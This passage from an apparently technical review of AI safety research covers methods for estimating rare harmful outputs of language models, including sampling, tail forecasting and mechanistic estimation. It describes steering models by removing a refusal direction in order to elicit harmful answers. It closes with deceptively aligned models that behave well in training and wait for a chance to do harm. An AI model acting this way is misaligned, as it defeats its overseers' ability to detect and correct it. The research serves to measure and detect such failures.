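Small random alterations are also harder to make to text than to images. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to the model's final internal activations instead of its input. It first fits a probability distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, then applies splitting to that distribution, using the target token's margin over the other tokens as the score. The method doesn't search for actual inputs, so it avoids many of the zero estimates that the searches produce. However, it estimates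 the probability of failure under the fitted distribution, which may give too little probability to extreme activations. In tests on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the method severely underestimated some probabilities, most clearly for hexadecimal strings, and further checks traced these errors to the fitted distribution.

The same work introduces a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero:

the integral from p to p̂ of (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt.

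The small number ε prevents the loss from becoming infinite, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, it penalizes both about equally. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss.

The choice of α changes which method ranks first. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, splitting outperformed Wu and Hilton's activation-based estimator on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly matched it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the activation-based estimator did better because its estimates tend to be too high.

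Underestimates are the dangerous errors for a rate claim, but a developer need not prefer an estimator that is usually too high. A developer who knows that an estimator is typically three times too low can multiply its output by three. Errors that vary between cases are harder to correct, because the multiplier has to be large enough for the worst underestimates, and no multiplier can correct an estimate of zero. Splitting's errors varied more from token to token than those of the activation-based estimator.

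### Rare answers to a fixed request

The estimates described so far are of p(D), where the input is random and the model is deterministic. Most of the sampling work published in 2026 instead estimates q(x), the probability that a randomised model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request x. Importance sampling also works for q(x), but the tester samples answers instead of inputs, using an altered model that gives harmful answers more often. Each answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model.

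Angell and colleagues make the altered model by steering. They compare the original model's internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly remove it from the activations as the model writes. The weight of an answer is a product over all its tokens, so even a modest alteration can make the weights vary widely. To limit this, they mix the steered and original models' probabilities for each token, and they can return to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests and then draw 1,000 answers to each request.

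For most requests, these estimates agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 answers. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, for example 500 samples for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. However, the comparison excludes requests for which the brute-force sample contained no harmful answers. It therefore provides little evidence about probabilities below 10⁻⁴, for which 10,000 answers usually include no harmful ones.

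Some of their estimates are far below that. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹². If the steered model had missed a more likely kind of harmful answer, the true probability could be 10⁻⁵, and 10,000 brute-force samples would probably not reveal the error.

A very low estimate for one request is also weak evidence about similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways that were not meant to get round the safety training. For the worst rewording of the request to Phi-4, the estimate was 0.15 per cent, about 300 million times higher than for the original. They also used estimates for 30 per cent of the rewordings to predict the risk from the rest, and the predictions were good. But the split was random, so almost every request had rewordings in both groups. The test therefore shows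 that the estimates can help predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the risk from new kinds of request.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no altered model. The original model writes many answers in parallel, and the method pauses at intervals to redistribute the sampling among the partial answers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers look as if they may turn harmful. Each partial answer starts with a weight of 0.001, so these 10 have a total weight of 0.01. The method replaces them with 500 copies that share the 0.01, and keeps 500 of the other 990, which share the remaining 0.99. The model then continues all 1,000. Each copy that ends in a harmful answer adds 0.00002 to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased however the method sorts the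 partial answers, but poor sorting makes it vary more between runs.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model, looking for toxic continuations of a fixed opening. For one opening, the best versions' estimates averaged within 1 to 4 per cent of the reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, while an adaptation of Angell and colleagues' method was 35 per cent too high. But the reference was based on only 13 toxic stories in about a million samples, so the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, a range that includes both results.

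The variation between repeated runs is more informative. The best version's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability itself. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 14,336 stories would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, and would need a little over twice as many stories to match the new method. By this measure, the adaptation of Angell and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary sampling, with a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. The developers of a competing method ran this test on one opening and one small model, so it doesn't refute the savings that Angell and colleagues report, but it suggests that savings measured in one setting may not carry over to another.

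A second test shows how a search can miss failures when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues first tuned each method to find stories above a certain toxicity score. They then lowered the threshold and reused the samples to estimate the larger probability of exceeding it. The two methods that steer towards the original target gave estimates about 60 per cent too low, because their samples contained too few of the newly included stories. The best version of the new method was wrong by about 1 per cent. A developer who reused samples after changing a catastrophe detector would have the same problem.

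*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also estimates probabilities over outputs. According to Angell and colleagues, it uses a random walk over whole answers, guided by a score for the behaviour of interest, and its experiments mostly concern how readable a small model's stories are. The framework could apply to harmful behaviour, but these experiments don't measure how accurate its estimates would be for that use.

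| Work | What is random | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Input | Model outputs a chosen token |
| *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* | Input | Model outputs a chosen token |
| Angell and colleagues | Output for a fixed request | Harmful, sycophantic or invented answer |
| Liu and colleagues | Output for a fixed prompt | Toxic story or harmful answer |
| *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* | Output for a fixed prompt | Story with unusual readability |

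### Extrapolating from near-failures

A developer can use q(x) for harmless-looking test queries to forecast failures on untested queries. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, call q(x) the elicitation probability of a query. They mainly forecast the largest elicitation probability among n deployment queries from a much smaller number m of test queries.

They first convert each elicitation probability to a score, −ln(−ln q(x)), which rises as q(x) rises. They take the ten highest scores and pair each with the fraction of test queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, the highest score is paired with 1/1,000 and the tenth highest with 1/100. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the fraction against the score and extend it to a fraction of 1/n.

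The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. One of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line on this plot, so Jones and colleagues call their approach the Gumbel-tail method.

A straight line means that ln(1/q) shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Extending the line gives:

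| Number of queries | Forecast of the largest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 per cent |
| 100,000 | 1.7 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5 per cent |

The developer has probably not seen any harmful answers, but can still forecast that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include a query that gets a harmful answer about one time in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for 19 kinds of dangerous information, using a language model to write 100,000 queries for each. To avoid sampling thousands of answers per query, they mostly defined q(x) as the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate directly. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared these forecasts with those of a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the test scores.

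The Gumbel-tail forecasts of the largest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline. However, their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the baseline. If the average error covers the same forecasts as the factor-of-ten figure, the 28 per cent that fell outside that range were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

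The baseline probably did worse because it uses all the queries, and most of them provide little information about the extremes. The simplest estimator in Wu and Hilton's benchmark, which fits a bell curve to the margins of ordinary inputs, had the same weakness. Its loss on the four-layer model was 2.48, barely better than the loss of 2.62 from guessing the same number every time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once, the quantity that a deployment claim limits. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. In a smaller experiment, they sampled answers and counted those that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The method's forecasts of whether the largest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75 per cent of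 the time.

All of these results depend on Jones and colleagues' assumptions that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. In the misuse experiments, one language model wrote both sets of queries from the same instructions. If attackers discover a new way to disguise requests, some of their queries may have elicitation probabilities near 1, even if the line fitted to earlier queries predicts much lower ones. The experiments also extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses a day would require extrapolating by six.

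### Rare types of failure that the test misses

Even when the distributions match, the forecast can fail if a small share of queries behaves differently from the rest. Suppose one query in 30,000 belongs to a type that the model answers harmfully half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 97 per cent chance of including none of this type, but a deployment of 90,000 will include three on average. A line fitted to a test that missed them describes only the other queries, and may forecast a largest elicitation probability of 1 per cent when the true value is 50 per cent.

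In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse this error mathematically and find that fitting a line to the ten highest scores tends to give forecasts that are too high for typical distributions. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34 per cent of forecasts were too low. Missing a type of failure pushes forecasts down, and this effect can be the larger of the two. The error also depends on the curvature of the tail, and real data may not follow one simple shape. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the tails differed greatly between scores and between sample sizes.

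They address this by training the model so that forecasts about it become more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a pool of tasks into a small test set and a larger deployment set, forecast the worst failures in the larger set from the smaller one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. At first, this often made models more predictable by making them fail more, so the method now blocks the parts of each update that would increase the risk on a task.

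Schwarzer and Niekum tried this training on a language model that had to keep a password secret and on a simulated agent that had to avoid hazards on a grid. In both cases, the forecasts for new sets of tasks became substantially more accurate, and the models still did their main tasks well. But they had built the rare failures into the training tasks themselves, using prompts optimised to extract the password and grids full of hazards. The experiments therefore show that training can help with a rare type of failure that the developer already knows how to produce, but not that it helps with an unknown type.

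### Error bars for a rate claim

A rate claim requires an upper bound on p(D), but importance sampling is much better at providing a lower bound. An unbiased, non-negative estimate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 20 times the true probability, because otherwise its average would be above the true probability. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that p(D) is at least 5 × 10⁻¹¹. No similar rule limits how far the true probability can lie above the estimate, as the file format example shows.

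The tester can get a guaranteed upper bound by drawing some inputs from D. If half of the N inputs come from D, then by the rule of three any one type of failure with a probability above 6/N would probably have appeared. With 65,536 inputs, that threshold is about 9 × 10⁻⁵. Drawing all the inputs from D would give 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the search hasn't improved the guaranteed bound. Any tighter bound depends on the assumption that the search has found the main types of failure.

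A benchmark can provide some evidence for that assumption. On the four-layer model, the random-walk search was typically wrong by a factor of about 5. If its errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, multiplying each estimate by 16 would give a figure at least as high as the true probability 95 per cent of the time. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ would then support a claim that the true rate is at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. This margin would apply to targets like those in the benchmark, with estimates corrected in the same way. It would be hard to defend for harmful behaviour in a full-sized model, where nobody has measured the errors at such low probabilities.

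Repeated runs of multilevel splitting on activations would show how much the estimate varies by chance, but every run fits the same kind of distribution and so may make the same error. Here too, the developer would need a margin based on comparisons with known probabilities.

A rate claim concerns the average of q(x) over inputs from D, so estimates for fixed requests leave another gap. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 requests from D and learns that q(x) is exactly zero for all of them. By the rule of three, up to 0.3 per cent of inputs from D could still fail every time. Testing more requests would lower this bound, but estimating q(x) more accurately for each request would not. The estimates can support precise claims about the requests tested, provided that the altered model has not missed a common kind of harmful answer.

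Jones and colleagues attach no uncertainty estimates to individual forecasts and suggest this as future work. From their results, a developer could say that the true value was more than ten times the forecast in at most 28 per cent of similar tests. That is much weaker than 95 per cent confidence, which could require a margin of several orders of magnitude. The developer would also have to state that the claim holds only if the test queries resemble deployment and attackers do not adapt.

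A developer can also run a second search that works differently. If one search gives 10⁻⁹ and the other gives 10⁻⁷, the higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because unbiased estimates are often far too low but seldom far too high. Agreement between the searches is weaker evidence of accuracy, because both can easily miss the same inputs if they follow the same gradients or start from the same idea of what a failure looks like.

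## Can the probability be computed from a model's internals without finding a failure?

Some failures are too well hidden for any practical search to find. In Wu and Hilton's example of a model that outputs SHA-256 hashes, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating its 256 bits as independent coin tosses. This estimate comes from knowing how the function works. A mechanistic estimate likewise deduces the probability of a neural network's output from the network's weights and structure.

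Treating the 256 bits as unrelated applies the **presumption of independence**, the rule of assuming that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have been trying since 2022 to turn this rule into a general method of estimation. If they succeeded for language models, a developer could estimate the probability of a failure that no red team can produce.

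### Multiplying the probabilities of separate conditions

The Alignment Research Center gives a simple example of how studying a model could reduce the number of runs needed to estimate its failure probability. Suppose the catastrophe detector flags an output only when three conditions all hold, each with probability 10⁻⁶. If someone who has studied the model, the detector and the input distribution knows that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure this, but the Center calculates that estimating the three conditions separately would take about 3 × 10⁶.

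Three million runs is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because a million runs have a 37 per cent chance of missing a given condition entirely. With 100 million runs, each condition turns up about 100 times, and the product of the estimated probabilities is accurate to within about 17 per cent. Ordinary sampling would still need ten billion times as many runs.

The saving depends on the conditions being independent. Suppose one in ten inputs that meet the first condition also meets the second, and one in ten that meet both also meets the third. The true probability is then 10⁻⁸, ten billion times the estimate. A sample of three million would probably contain no input that meets two conditions, so the tester would see nothing wrong. A sample of 100 million would contain about ten, and a tester who looked for overlaps would discover the mistake. If the overlaps were one in 10,000 instead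 of one in ten, even the larger sample would probably contain none, and the estimate would still be 10,000 times too low.

### Recombining parts of sampled runs

Wu and Hilton applied the presumption of independence to trained language models with a method they call **quadratic logit decomposition**. Just before one of their models chooses a token, it has reduced the input to a list of 512 numbers, its final activations. A fixed matrix then turns these into a score, or logit, for every possible token. The method has four steps:

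1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activations for each.
2. Choose a direction in the space of activations that favours the target token. Split each recorded list into a part *a* along that direction and a remainder *b*, in such a way that *a* and *b* are uncorrelated across the sample.
3. Treat *a* and *b* as independent, and combine every *a* with every *b*. This gives n² artificial activations.
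4. Report the share of these for which the target token has the highest score.

Wu and Hilton choose the direction of the smallest departure from typical activations that makes the model output the target, measured relative to how much the activations normally vary. Their budget of 65,536 runs yields about 4.3 billion combinations. A program can count the successful ones without checking each one by first sorting the values of *a*.

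Suppose the model outputs the target only when *a* and *b* are both unusually large, and each is that large in one input in 30,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs will contain about two with a large *a* and two with a large *b*, but probably none with both. Combining the *a* values with the *b* values from different inputs gives an estimate of about one in 900 million, which is correct if *a* and *b* are independent.

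However, the second step only makes the parts uncorrelated, which is weaker than independence. Suppose *a* and *b* are always equally extreme, but *b* has the same sign as *a* only half the time. Their correlation is zero, yet both are large and positive for one input in 60,000, about 15,000 times as often as the method would estimate.

In Wu and Hilton's tests, quadratic logit decomposition did better than fitting a bell curve to the target's margin, but worse than both of their search methods. It is only partly mechanistic, because it still needs sampled runs and uses the model's structure only at the last step. But unlike a search, it can give a positive estimate when no sampled input fails.

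### Passing a distribution through the network

A more mechanistic method does not require running the model. The Alignment Research Center describes it for a network of successive layers, with the catastrophe detector attached as extra layers at the end. The tester starts from the input distribution and estimates the distribution of activations after each layer. The last distribution gives the probability that the detector flags the output.

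In the simplest version, the tester models each layer's activations as a multivariate normal distribution, which needs only an average for each neuron and a covariance for each pair. A typical layer first takes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, which keeps the distribution normal. It then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is no longer normal, so the tester calculates its averages and covariances and treats it as a normal distribution with those values.

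A normal approximation can greatly underestimate a tail probability even when its mean and variance are exactly right. For example, a tiny invented network takes two independent inputs, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, applies ReLU to each, and adds the results. A failure is a sum above 6. After ReLU, each number has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, so the sum has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.83. A normal distribution with these values exceeds 6 with probability 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The true probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, more than 70,000 times higher, because nearly all sums above 6 come from two positive inputs, which ReLU leaves unchanged.

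A tester can describe each layer in more detail. One of the Center's proposals treats the activations as a sum of many features that switch on independently, and derives each layer's features from those of the layer before. Deciding which features to keep is difficult because the usual criterion favors those that help describe typical inputs accurately. A "lethality" feature might add almost nothing to that description and yet determine whether the model ever does something catastrophic. The Center regards finding a better criterion as a major open question.

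### A network that computes the same thing twice

A counterexample from the Center shows that more detail would not fix every problem. Let h be a complicated function that outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no pattern that the estimator can detect. The first layer of a network computes h(x) and passes it on with x. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values agree. They always agree, so the network always outputs 1.

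Layer-by-layer modelling puts the probability at 50 per cent. Its model of the first layer includes how often h(x) is 1, which is half the time, but not how h(x) depends on x. At the second layer, it therefore treats the old and new values as independent coin tosses. If a failure required 30 such agreements, each involving a different function, the method would estimate its probability at 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, even though the network would fail every time.

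The Center hopes that an estimator could detect that both layers perform the same computation, and then treat h(x) as one coin toss. The estimator would have to model all the layers together, which leads to another difficulty. If the tester's model gives probability only to sets of activations that some real input could produce, then its estimate is exactly right for some distribution of inputs. The estimate can therefore be above zero only if a failing input exists.

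Suppose a function with N possible inputs is equally likely to fail on none of them or on exactly one, and finding out which is computationally infeasible. A reasonable estimate of its failure probability is 1/(2N), but the tester's model generally has to give zero. If the tester instead allows impossible sets of activations, a network that checks its own activations for consistency will appear to fail checks that it always passes. The Center concludes that estimates should probably come from summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, without specifying a complete distribution.

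### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Center adopted a more concrete goal, the **matching sampling principle**. This is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator can do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computing, if it gets a short explanation of the specific network's structure. Even a "short" explanation can be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people, because only the estimator has to use it.

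Let M now stand for the model and detector combined, with weights θ. Its input has two parts, a context c and a random part x. Let π be the explanation, G the estimator, and 1/ε² the number of runs that sampling would be allowed. The principle requires G to take no more time than those runs, up to a constant factor, and to satisfy

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x M(c, x)],

where E_c and E_x are averages over random choices of c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. The left-hand side is the estimator's average squared error. The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling. The context is included because an explanation of a single probability could simply state the answer, whereas a short explanation cannot list the answers for every context.

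The estimator also has to be mechanistic, which the Center defines only loosely, as reasoning from structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, the explanation supports only an estimate of 0 for its average output, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator checks. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation implies that the other inputs behave like those 100.

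The Center defends the principle by arguing that a network's average output either has a structural cause, which an explanation can describe, or is effectively due to chance. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might give 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, where a naive calculation suggests 50. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Suppose the output depends on only ten of the bits, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. An estimator that is told which ten bits matter can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer.

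Matching the accuracy of sampling would not by itself help with rare failures. For a failure probability p and N runs, the right-hand side of the inequality is about p/N. If p is 10⁻⁹ and N is a million, this allows a typical error of 3 × 10⁻⁸, about 30 times the probability itself. An estimator that always outputs zero would satisfy the inequality, because its error is only p. The Center expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would be much more accurate than sampling when a network has a lot of structure, as trained networks do. The Center's hopes for rare failures depend on this expectation, which the inequality doesn't guarantee.

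### Wide networks with random weights

The most developed result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks described above. (Gabriel Wu, who worked with Hilton on the earlier benchmark, is a different person.) Every layer has n neurons, every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard normal variables. The task is to estimate the average output of one such network from its weights.

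Their method passes **cumulants** from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. The third order measures lopsidedness. The tester chooses a maximum order K and ignores higher orders. In the small network above, K = 2 gave the poor estimate of the tail, and a higher K would account for the lopsidedness that ReLU introduces.

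In a wide network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input is close to normal and the ignored cumulants are small. The average squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but the variance of a single neuron does not, so Wu and colleagues use a more precise calculation for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. When they left out this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

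For a fixed number of layers, the method provably reaches a small enough target error about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial. At a width of 256 and for the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, using cumulants up to fourth order made the method worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has optimised them for real hardware.

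To test rare events, Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a check for whether its input exceeded 3. Their mechanistic estimates, which used third-order cumulants, took about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs, which are of little use for estimating probabilities much below one in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times lower, about two in a million, the mechanistic estimates had a typical error of under 30 per cent. Sampling would need around six million runs to be as accurate. The method continued to outperform sampling and three other baselines down to probabilities of about two in 100 million.

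These events are simple, because each depends on whether a single number crosses a threshold. But the mechanistic method's advantage here grew as the event became rarer, which is what a developer concerned with tail probabilities would want.

Wu and colleagues also trained a network on mechanistic estimates. They used gradient descent to train a network of width 8 to match a random network of width 16, reducing the estimated difference between their outputs. This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. They suggest the estimates may have become less accurate as the smaller network's weights stopped being random. The experiment did not involve a rare failure, so it doesn't show that training on a mechanistic estimate can remove one.

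### Trained networks and the estimation contest

The Center compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the remaining step would be to update the estimate each time training changes them. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that ignores all cumulants above order K would miss them. The Center suspects that the estimator will need some form of advice about which cumulants to track, and that the developer could build up this advice during training.

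Results for trained networks are much more limited. Wu and colleagues credit Fischer and colleagues with a similar 2022 method that used averages and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. In 2025 the Center reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. It did not expect cumulant propagation to work even there. It planned to record summary quantities during training and calculate the average output from them, but had not found an efficient way to do the whole calculation.

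In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described good estimation from the weights of trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". The contest, run with the company AIcrowd, therefore uses random networks. Contestants write a program that takes a network's weights and estimates its neurons' average activations within a fixed computing budget. AIcrowd allows any method, including sampling, and ranks the programs by their accuracy on the final layer.

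The first full phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive. Submissions for the new phase close on 17 October 2026.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial survey of contestants' write-ups prepared with help from a language model, describes one team's improved mechanistic method. By the team's own measurements, the method reduced the squared error at layer 32 by 77 per cent compared with third-order cumulants. The error was still about eight times that of a method that runs the network on carefully spaced inputs.

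The two approaches may work best together. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry in the second phase that gives 75 per cent of the weight to a propagation method and 25 per cent to sampling.

These results concern average activations, so they do not contradict the finding that mechanistic estimates do particularly well on rare events. But they suggest that depth is a serious obstacle even when the weights are random. For trained language models, the closest methods to mechanistic estimation with published tests are still hybrids such as quadratic logit decomposition, which performed worse than search.

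### Is accurate estimation computationally feasible?

One objection is that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has ever found a fast method. The Center illustrates this with logical formulas such as

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

Each variable is true or false, and an assignment satisfies the formula if it makes all three clauses true. With thousands of variables and clauses, even determining whether any assignment works can be infeasible. A model could in principle fail exactly when its input satisfies such a formula, and an accurate estimate of its failure probability would then show whether a satisfying assignment exists.

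A best guess is still easy to make. A clause with three different variables is false for only one of their eight possible settings, so it is true with probability 7/8. Treating the three clauses as independent gives (7/8)³, or 67 per cent, compared with the true figure of 62.5 per cent (20 of the 32 assignments). An estimator can improve on such guesses by using the formula's structure. For example, if a variable appears in 20 clauses and never with a "not", making it true satisfies all 20.

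The Center accepts that accurate estimates of tail probabilities are probably infeasible in general, but suggests that a best guess may be good enough. For a formula chosen at random, multiplying the clause probabilities gives the exact average over all the formulas that might have been chosen. If training selected the formula because it was easy to satisfy, that guess could be badly wrong. But information about the selection was then available to the training process, and a parallel process using a similar amount of compute might collect the same information. The Center hopes that an estimate using as much information as is available to the model or its training process would be accurate enough to detect a model that deliberately causes harm.

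NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and nobody has shown that the networks developers train are among them. The same hardness also limits search. But random sampling has one advantage, because n runs without a failure support an upper bound of 3/n on the failure probability of any network, however complicated. A mechanistic estimator lacks that guarantee but might give a much lower estimate.

### Correlations in the world and long chains of actions

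The presumption of independence can also fail because of the inputs. David Matolcsi, who had worked on the Center's research for a year, makes this criticism in *Low Probability Estimation*. He imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, each property appears twice. If the properties were independent, the probability of a prompt having all three would be (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹².

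But people who write extremely unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. If one in ten extremely untrue prompts is also unnecessary, and one in ten of those is also unkind, the true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 250,000 times the estimate. The model's weights need not reflect this correlation, because it comes from the people who write prompts.

According to Matolcsi, the Center holds that nobody can hope to do better, and that the estimate should include the correlation if the model's weights represent it. He finds this reasonable, but thinks it makes the method of little practical use for predicting how often ordinary misbehaviour will occur. A developer might be able to measure the correlation directly by looking for the three properties in a million logged prompts. The developer would need to know what the properties are and have an efficient way to recognise them, and Matolcsi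 notes that real ones would probably not have convenient names such as "unkindness".

The objection is strongest against a deployment claim. A rate claim can use a distribution the developer has defined mathematically, such as Wu and Hilton's independent tokens, for which the correlations between inputs are known exactly. Properties inside the model could still be correlated, but those correlations would follow from the weights and the definition of the distribution.

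Matolcsi's greatest doubt is whether the method can work at all for realistic behaviour. His proposed test is to estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". The model could reach that ending through a vast number of stories, and Matolcsi thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible. If the model can also search the web as it writes, the probability depends on what it finds there, which its weights do not contain.

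According to him, the Center usually replies that its estimates only have to be as good as the information contained in the model, not accurate in absolute terms. Wu and Hilton acknowledge the gap. Their tests covered only single tokens, but the behaviours that matter probably involve long outputs or plans carried out in the world.

Long outputs also bring back the problem of repeated computation, because a language model uses the same weights for every token it writes. If it has 50 layers and writes 1,000 tokens, its later choices can depend on up to 50,000 layers of computation, many of them doing related things. The Center expects even random networks that reuse their weights to be much harder than the ones it has solved, since far more structure can arise in them by chance. Current methods already lose accuracy at depths of 8 to 32 layers.

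### A bound or a best guess

Mechanistic methods currently produce best guesses. The theorems of Wu and colleagues limit the average squared error over many random networks, and the matching sampling principle would limit it over many contexts. Such a limit allows a weak claim about individual cases. If the typical error is 30 per cent of the probability, as in the rare-event test, at most one network in 20 can have an error above about 134 per cent. But this holds only for networks drawn at random from the tested class, and a trained model is not one of them.

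The Center's version of the principle for trained networks would average over the random choices made in training. That would be useful to a developer who trained many models, but developers usually want to release one particular model. The Center also doesn't require the estimator to be able to verify the explanation it receives. It argues that accuracy on average is enough, and that some true facts about a network, such as that it came from an unlucky training run, have no short proof. An outside auditor might therefore be unable to check the explanation and would have to trust the process that produced it.

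When an explanation leaves out a reason for failure, the estimate will often be too low. The estimator that returned 100/2ⁿ given 100 outputs of 1 followed its rules, but if the network always outputs 1, that estimate is too low by a factor of 2ⁿ/100. A proof would not have this problem, because it must cover every possible cause of failure, including those nobody has identified.

A best guess can still help a developer weigh expected losses, provided it includes doubt about the method. The three conditions have an estimated joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If the developer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a hidden connection makes the true figure 10⁻⁸, the expected failure probability is about 10⁻¹⁰, or 100 million times the estimate. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the independence assumption is wrong, so measuring the three conditions more precisely would barely change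 it.

A best guess is not enough to establish a worst-case claim with a threshold of zero. The function with N inputs has either no failing input or one, and the estimate is 1/(2N) in both cases.

The developer can support a rate claim by combining the mechanistic estimate with ordinary tests. Suppose a failure requires three conditions that each hold in one input in a thousand. If the conditions are independent, the estimated failure rate is 10⁻⁹, and each pair should occur together about ten times in ten million runs. If one pair occurs together 5,000 times, the independence assumption is wrong. If every pair occurs about as often as expected and no run fails, the developer has some evidence for 10⁻⁹ as a best guess. The upper bound with 95 per cent confidence is still 3 × 10⁻⁷, the same as without the mechanistic estimate.

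## Can an estimate expose a model that chooses when to misbehave?

Most of the failures discussed so far are accidents, in which training has left some input that the model handles badly. The Alignment Research Center defines a deceptively aligned model as a malign system that pretends to be benign. Such a model would behave well until it judged that misbehaving would succeed. For example, a deceptive engineering assistant would avoid suggesting a doomsday device during training and look for a chance to suggest one when it could do real harm.

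*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives a reason training might produce a model that chooses when to misbehave. A model may learn what its developers reward before training has given it the aims they want. It then has an incentive to act as if it had those aims, because doing so keeps training from changing its actual aims.

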